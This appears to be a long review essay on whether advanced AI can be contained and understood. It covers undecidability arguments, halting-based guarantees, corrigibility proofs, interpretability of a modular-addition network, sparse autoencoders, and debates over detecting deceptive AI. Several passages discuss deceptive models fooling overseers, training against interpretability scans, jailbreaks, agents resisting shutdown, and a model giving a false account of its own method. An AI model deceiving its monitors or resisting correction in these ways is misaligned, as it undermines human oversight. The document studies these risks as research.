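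To apply a theorem about all programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. An early version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), concluded that containment is impossible in principle. By 2021 they had narrowed this to "total containment". They also granted that people can predict some programs, and that approximate checkers might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

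### Checking one program instead of all of them

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published in February 2021 by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that developers need to check only the programs they mean to run, and can write those programs to be easier to check. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

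Imagine a hospital pump that gives a painkiller on the instructions of an AI system nobody understands. The AI outputs a number, *request*, and a one-line program sets the dose in milligrams:

*dose* = max(0, min(*request*, 2))

The smaller of *request* and 2 is at most 2. The larger of that number and 0 is at least 0 and still at most 2. Every dose is therefore between 0 and 2 milligrams, whatever the AI does, and the proof doesn't depend on how the AI works.

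It leaves some dangers uncovered. Somebody has to know that 2 milligrams is safe for this patient. The designer must also limit the hourly total, because if the AI outputs 2 a hundred times in an hour, the pump will give 200 milligrams even though each dose is permitted. But these gaps come from requirements the designer didn't think to include, not from Turing's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues' illustration has since become evidence for CSER's point. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others had not been proved to run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof,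 which confirmed that the known machine was a busy beaver. The general problem remains undecidable. The proof for five states will not carry over to every larger number, and the work needed grows without limit.

The assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program is also doubtful. CSER replies that engineers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. The ability to run any program also does not make a system dangerous by itself. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but the harm it can do depends on what it is connected to.

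Another limit is that the theorem rules out only a checker that is always right. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) explains that no analysis of arbitrary programs can always finish, approve only safe programs and approve every safe program. A checker can do the first two by rejecting whatever it cannot verify. But Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the controller must also allow everything harmless, which means a cautious controller fails even if it prevents all harm. A checker that rejects nearly everything does, however, make the AI nearly useless.

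A controller also doesn't have to predict everything a program will do before it starts. A controller can easily contain HaltHarm by letting it run and refusing the call to HarmHumans(). A programmer could understand every line of HaltHarm, including the Fermat search inside it, and still have no idea whether it would ever reach that call. The programmer could nevertheless make it harmless in a minute.

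Real harm is seldom labelled as such. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* describes a result by Ray on gates that inspect each action before an agent takes it. Such a gate can enforce a rule if it can tell from the actions so far whether the agent has broken it. This is simple for a rule such as "never spend more than £500", but nobody knows how to build a gate that enforces "never manipulate anyone".

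Yampolskiy accepts the point about particular programs in theory but expects it to fail in practice. In *On Controllability of AI*, he notes that a top machine learning conference drew about 10,000 people and its safety workshop at most 100. He estimates that if safety researchers are ten times as productive as everyone else, they have about a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91 per cent chance of an "arbitrary" one. Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first general AI, and carelessness does not make a program undecidable. But he has a point about current methods, because developers obtain a model's weights by training and do not choose them to be easy to check. A trained network is still one particular program, and researchers have proved facts about the accuracy of very small ones, but CSER's advice to write transparent code is hard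 to apply to trained networks.

### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should build guarantees into a system's design instead of testing for them afterwards. Developers would start with operations that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Ordinary neural networks already have one useful property of this kind. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic.

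Suppose there is also a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs are *L* bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^*L* of them and apply the judge to each result. This makes the question decidable, but the search is infeasible in practice. A hundred bits is about twelve letters, and at a billion tests a second the full set would take some 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge on each output as it appears, and to substitute a harmless stock answer whenever the judge rejects one. Like the limit on the pump, this works for a network that nobody understands. It adds running time and reduces accuracy somewhat, and they admit that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

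Agents break the guarantee. A chatbot's answer always ends because developers cap its length, but an agent calls the model again and again. Nothing ensures that this outer loop ends, and a judge that looks at one output at a time may miss what a series of them adds up to, as with the pump. One remedy is a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. Another is to give it the objective

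*U* = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter works whatever the agent's aims are. The formula works only if the agent really pursues *U*, and whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers specify is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to solve. They are careful to add that halting makes alignment decidable and does not make a system aligned.

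Halting is decidable in principle for every real computer. A machine with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* configurations, so if it runs for more than 2^*M* steps without new input, it has repeated one and will loop for ever. The obstacle to checking real systems is the amount of computation required. A single megabit of memory allows about 2^1,000,000 configurations, while Melo and colleagues suggest something like 2^80 as a tractable limit.

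In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that an attacker may have modified. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever resist correction or shutdown, but a procedure can efficiently certify that an agent won't resist within a limited number of steps. Nayebi also proves that, in a simplified game with an off switch, an agent that ranks deference to people above its task will always wait for their decision. This shows that control is possible, but the proof covers only agents with those priorities or something close to them, and ordinary training may not produce such an agent.

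### Unexplainable decisions

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages on the basis of 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be easy to understand, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also affected the decision.

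To generalise this, he treats an explanation as lossless compression, meaning something shorter than the full model that keeps all the relevant information. Some strings of bits cannot be compressed. There are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter ones (four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty string), so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same is true at every length, and any one method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten bits or more.

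Unlike most strings, however, a trained network is not random noise. A table of the tax due on every salary up to a million pounds would fill many books, but the rule "withhold 20 per cent" replaces all of them. OpenAI's researchers found a similarly short account of how a small model closes quotation marks. Counting strings does not show whether a particular large network has a structure that people can describe briefly.

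An explanation of one decision does not have to reproduce the whole model. Suppose a bank could prove that its network refuses every applicant who earns less than £20,000 and owes more than £50,000, whatever the other 98 facts about the applicant are. That rule would explain such a refusal briefly and exactly. Some decisions may have no explanation of this sort. Yampolskiy answers that an AI limited to explainable decisions would make worse ones. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that clear explanations are impossible.

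He adds that people could not follow some accurate explanations even if a superintelligence supplied them. This is plausible, but it matters less for control than it seems to. In one of his examples, a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that checkmate follows in 12 moves. A good player can check those moves without knowing how the program found them.

### Four kinds of control

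In *On Controllability of AI* Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop |
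| Delegated | Does not wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could do with a workout |

He argues that none of these gives people both safety and control with certainty. He challenges explicit control with a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" fails to obey no matter what it does. Delegated control puts the AI in charge. The other two trade some safety for some control.

The paradox proves that no machine can obey every order, since some orders contradict themselves. It has no bearing on whether people can steer, correct and stop the machine. A passenger who gives a car a contradictory order can still stop it if the brake works. The trade-off between safety and control is more serious, because a car that obeys everyone will obey someone who is drunk. But people can limit who gives which orders, and the car on the hard shoulder seems to have lost very little safety or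 control.

Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe, and that "safer" AI is the best anyone can hope for. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from Turing's theorem and a related one by Kurt Gödel that perfect alignment is unattainable. They therefore call attempts to enforce uniform alignment futile, and would rather have AI systems with different aims keep one another in check. In their experiment, chatbots held ten ethical debates, and models with freely available weights changed their positions more often than proprietary ones when provoked. The experiment provides evidence about how easily chatbots sway one another in debate, but it did not test whether one could stop another from doing damage.

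Yampolskiy writes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, but he doubts that this will be enough, because people might not get another chance after a superintelligence fails once. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a spoken version of his argument, in which he compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while it modified itself.

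However, a risk that never reaches zero need not end in disaster. A constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year would leave a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century, while a 0.01 per cent chance would leave a 99 per cent chance. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would stay below 2 per cent for ever. The theorems on halting and compression do not establish how large the yearly risk is or whether it rises or falls. Yampolskiy expects control to weaken as AI becomes more capable. He may be right, but this is a forecast about engineering that he has not proved.

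## A small network explained completely

Theorems about all possible programs don't settle whether people can explain one particular trained network. The best evidence that they can comes from a network trained only to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, just as hours on a clock start over after 12.

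There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network, which had about 227,000 weights, on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. Early in training it answered every training question correctly and did badly on the others, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues studied the trained network's internal workings to find out what it had learned.

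### Addition on a circle

Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly round a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder. The network represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many steps round the circle separate one number from the next. The network combines two numbers using the identities

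cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, which happens only for the right answer.

Modulus 7 is small enough to work by hand. With *k* = 1, *w* is about 51.4 degrees. To add 3 and 5, start with the cosine and sine for 3, which are −0.901 and 0.434, and those for 5, which are −0.223 and −0.975. The identities give 0.623 and 0.782, which are the cosine and sine for 1. The scores are:

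| *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart. The right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so a tiny error anywhere in the network could change the result. The network avoided this problem by using five frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, the answers that nearly tie are those 8 away from the right one, but at frequency 35 those answers score −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

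McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer modulo 113 beats every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score, and twelve are enough for a modulus of a million.

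### Checking the explanation by removing parts

An explanation can fit a network's weights and still be wrong about what the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation and measured how the error changed. The error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the error rose by only 3 per cent.

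They then used the explanation to look back over training, measuring how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between then and pass 9,400, it built the circular method, but its test results stayed poor. The test results jumped only after that, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

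Someone who watched only the network's behaviour would have seen no sign of the new ability for 8,000 passes, and then it would have appeared suddenly. Understanding the mechanism therefore has an advantage that matters for control, because overseers would like to know about a new ability before it appears. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network, and even then they had no general way to predict when the ability would appear.

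### The clock and the pizza

Other networks that learn the same task perfectly may work differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method described above the "clock" and describes a second one, the "pizza", which appeared in networks with weak or fixed attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others.

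A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which lies inside it, and works out which slice the midpoint falls in. The score becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The same answer scores highest, but its lead now depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. In the modulus 7 example, the right answer to 3 + 5 scores 0.62 instead of 1. The right answer to 2 + 6 is the same, but it scores only 0.22 because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

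Zhong and colleagues worked with modulus 59. In their main pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. The network needed several circles to compensate for one another's errors. It was right 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

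Later work suggests that the clock and the pizza are much more alike than they first appeared. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one general method, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers and the groups overlap at the right one. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined those Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock network formed the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network. The researchers conclude that a pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

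This changes the 2023 account of how the network reaches its final scores, but not the account of the scores themselves. The deletion tests were good at showing which frequencies mattered but much weaker at showing how the network combined them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the original explanation described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer, but not how the layer turned one into the other. They found that in pizza networks the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve.

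*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why training finds sines and cosines, using a simpler network without attention. It proves that frequencies compete inside each neuron, and that the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment outgrows the rest. Researchers have spent nearly four years refining the explanation of a network that adds two numbers, and it is not quite complete. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, which appeared in October 2026, says that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces this structure.

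### Measuring understanding by the guarantee it yields

If an explanation can pass its tests and still need revising, researchers need a stricter way to grade it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the explanation to prove that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

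Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Attention to a number is about 3.4 times as strong as attention to the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the network copies it to the output. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation, and ran them on every network. Wherever a strategy left something unexplained, the proof had to assume the worst case.

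| What the proof uses | Computing steps | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into three pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The division, and what each pathway does | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about a four-millionth of the work of the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Across the strategies, proofs that left less of the network unexplained tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, those whose explanation matched the network more closely tended to give higher guarantees. Gross and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the second relationship is loose. In the type of proof where it was clearest, how closely the explanation matched the network accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

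Researchers have since used the method to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks that learn a family of operations that includes modular addition, and finds that a new explanation gives tighter guarantees from shorter proofs than earlier explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to judge how accurate and simple any such explanation is.

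These results support the weak reading of premise 3, since a better explanation gave a stronger guarantee for the same amount of work. However, the best guarantee in the table needs no explanation. Understanding is valuable here as a substitute for tests that would take too long to run. A guarantee of average accuracy also does not amount to control, because a network with guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent could fail on exactly the inputs an adversary would choose.

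### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was leftover noise. Once they had described the main pattern in a part of the network, what remained was small and had no structure they could recognise. These remainders caused little error in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. When several parts were multiplied together, that worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some proof strategies guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

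The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to build a proof for a language model automatically, because writing each one by hand had been the bottleneck. It relies on a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all the model's layers with one shared list of features. The possible error ε after layer *l* obeys

ε(*l*) ≤ *K* × ε(*l* − 1) + new error

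where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* were 1.5 in every layer, an error would grow up to 58-fold over ten layers, even with no new errors on the way. The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but none for the whole model.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how much simplified stand-ins for the layers of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, can differ from the real layers when words are replaced with synonyms. The stand-ins for the later layers matched so poorly that Ladner and Althoff doubt they allow any meaningful interpretation there. Retraining one stand-in cut its proven maximum error by about 90 per cent, but their tools cannot yet check a whole model at once.

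### From 227,000 weights to billions

Some of what researchers learned from the small network carries over to a much larger one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and identifies 28 neurons that help it add using sines and cosines. To work out which month comes a given number of months after another, the model adds in base 10 and then converts the result to a month. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a general mechanism is a reason to trust the model on sums nobody has tested, provided the model keeps using that mechanism.

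But those 28 neurons are a tiny part of Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 35,000 times as many weights as the network Nanda and colleagues explained. Llama-3.1-8B is itself small by current standards. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

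The networks differ even more in their number of possible inputs. Anyone with a laptop can test the adding network on all 12,769 sums and know that it works without understanding it. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 word fragments, so there are roughly 10^51 possible inputs just ten fragments long.

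## Anthropic's 2027 target for reading its models, and the dispute over research priorities

Nobody can test a large language model on every possible input, so anyone who relies on one has to trust it in untested situations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks developers should reduce the need for such trust by learning to read what happens inside the model. His April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, set a 2027 target for doing so, which makes his version of the argument easier to check than most.

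Amodei wrote that nobody knows precisely why a model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He traced many of AI's dangers to this ignorance. Developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour that they cannot predict, and they can find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) only by trying prompts until one works. He compared testing a model for deceit by talking to it to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

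Amodei called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Doctors used ether and aspirin before anyone knew how the drugs worked, which suggests otherwise, and one of his footnotes lists systems, such as economies, that people understand and sometimes control in principle but not in detail. His argument does not depend on the claim. He wrote that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that each advance makes problems easier to find, which is the weak reading of premise 3. The urgency comes from what he called a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models.

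### A scanner for AI, and two dates

Amodei compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether the drug is working. Developers would likewise scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, then retrain it and scan it again.

The second scan is informative only if the treatment did not target the scan. If developers trained a model until its scan came back clean, they might change what the scan shows without fixing the underlying problem. Amodei therefore compared interpretability to a test set, the questions that developers keep out of training to check what a model has learned. He advised companies not to train their production models directly on interpretability results, and not to consult those results too often during a training run, because each change made in response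 makes the test slightly less independent of the training.

He said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. Missing the 2027 goal would not refute this longer-term prediction. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

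The 2027 goal is less exact than it looks because Amodei did not define "reliably" or "model problems". Knowing whether a tool finds most problems also requires counting the ones it misses, which researchers can do only for problems they have planted. He mentioned one such exercise, in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

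### Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

Amodei's optimism rested on recent progress with an old obstacle, which is that most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a combination of neurons instead of one of its own. Suppose a network has only two neurons but uses three concepts. It could store them as three directions spread evenly round a circle:

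cat = (1, 0), chair = (−0.5, 0.87), bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron helps represent all three concepts, so it doesn't stand for any one of them, but each concept still has its own direction. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once. If all three are equally active, they cancel out.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. It converts the model's activity *x* into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. In a common version, training minimises

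|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activity and the features *f* cannot be negative. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, the activity (1, 0) could come from one unit of cat, or from two units of cat plus one each of chair and bread. Both rebuild it perfectly, but the features add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so training favours the simpler account.

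Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One feature represented genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

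### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the graphs on an 18-layer model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

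The researchers first trained a stand-in, built from 30 million features, for the layers that contain the model's neurons. The stand-in differs somewhat from the original on any given prompt, so they added "error nodes", which make up the difference but which nobody can interpret. They copied the attention patterns from the original without explaining them. With those patterns held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error nodes, so they could calculate each contribution. They drew the contributions as a graph, removed the weak connections, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

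The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A more direct shortcut operates alongside this path. The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers also tested the original model. When they suppressed its Texas features and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real.

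### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. Its features respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and lead to a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had memorised the addition table for single digits.

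Both paths are needed to get the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, while the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The estimate can be wrong by almost 5 in either direction without changing the result.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its own method of adding was whatever training happened to produce. A model can therefore give a false account of itself without aiming to deceive anyone. The false account does no harm here because the sum is right, but a reviewer who relied on it would have approved a method the model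 did not use.

The same features also work outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone who understood the feature from simple sums could have predicted that change, which a description fitted to one prompt would not allow.

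These examples are the successes, however. Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also warn that the limits of their tools bias the sample. The method does not establish whether dangerous behaviour falls in the readable quarter or in the rest, which an auditor would want to know. Anthropic has since published code and an interface that others can use to study open models, as it announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

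### Simpler tools beat sparse autoencoders

A month before Amodei's essay, researchers at Google DeepMind had become much less hopeful about sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method was a step towards understanding models, it should already help with some task that people cared about for other reasons. They chose detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 more from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

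The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. A probe multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoders' reconstruction of the activity also did worse, so the autoencoders had apparently lost useful information.

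The team made improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It turned to more practical subjects, such as comparing two versions of a model and studying models that researchers had trained to deceive. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders.

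In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. An autoencoder with features for right, left, up and down could rebuild any activity perfectly, but only "right" would match one of the three concepts. The penalty on using many features is supposed to prevent this, but evidently it often fails.

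None of this shows that looking inside a model is useless, because linear probes also read internal activity. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well probes worked and thought they could monitor leading models with little computation. But to build a probe, researchers must already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. Autoencoders appealed partly because they might reveal problems nobody had thought of. They did so once in the DeepMind study, by showing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, though the team thought it could have found this without them.

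Google DeepMind also continued to work in the field. In December 2025, it released what VandeHei and Allen describe as the largest open set of interpretability tools so far.

### Whether a scan could rule out deception

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on both the adding network and the autoencoder study, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He wrote it partly in response to Amodei, then corrected it to acknowledge that Amodei had not called interpretability the "only" path.

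Nanda now thinks the argument he gave up applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. The argument is attractive because a capable deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but would seem to have much more trouble faking its internal activity. However, the tools for reading models also make errors, and researchers who find no deception may have missed it. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of a model or 99.99 per cent to be confident that there is none.

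One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that had accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Nanda's main concern was whether the idea was feasible. He said he might accept it under a stricter definition of understanding, but disagreed under the current one, because features might not mean quite what researchers think, and something harmful could survive in the part they believed they understood. The adding network gives this worry some support, because researchers had to revise their account of how it worked after that account had passed careful tests.

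Nanda would combine many imperfect checks. Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of deceptive models. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 0.1 per cent, which is about the level he tentatively calls highly reliable. If they all miss the same models, the combined rate is still 10 per cent. Interpretability is valuable on this view because it may catch deceptive models that behavioural tests miss.

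Nanda also thinks behavioural tests can be made much harder for models to fool. Researchers could edit a model's visible reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it is not being tested, question several copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt a model to reveal its aims. A commenter objected that companies train commercial models hard to sound friendly. This might make their words less trustworthy than those of the models researchers experiment on, and their internal activity comparatively more trustworthy. Nanda accepted the concern but thought some of his tests could work despite such training.

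Nanda was not very confident in his forecast, and said he could not reason well about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. But his view has not softened. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

### Whether models are too complex to explain

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott object to trying to explain a model from its parts upwards. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, nor do psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph, and argue that if someone did, it would suggest that the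 model had never needed to be so large. A summary would also leave out the rare cases that simple rules do not cover, which are often the dangerous ones.

An attribution graph avoids this difficulty by covering only one answer at a time, but a new prompt may need a new graph, and most graphs do not give a satisfying explanation. AI systems can do some of the interpretation, as they do when Anthropic uses them to label features. But the resulting explanation is longer than any person could check, so people would have to trust the AI systems that produced it.

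The history Hendrycks and Hiscott recount is harder to dismiss. Researchers have repeatedly believed an explanation because it looked sensible, and found its exceptions later. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model, looked convincing until a 2020 study found that some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task, but those components did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

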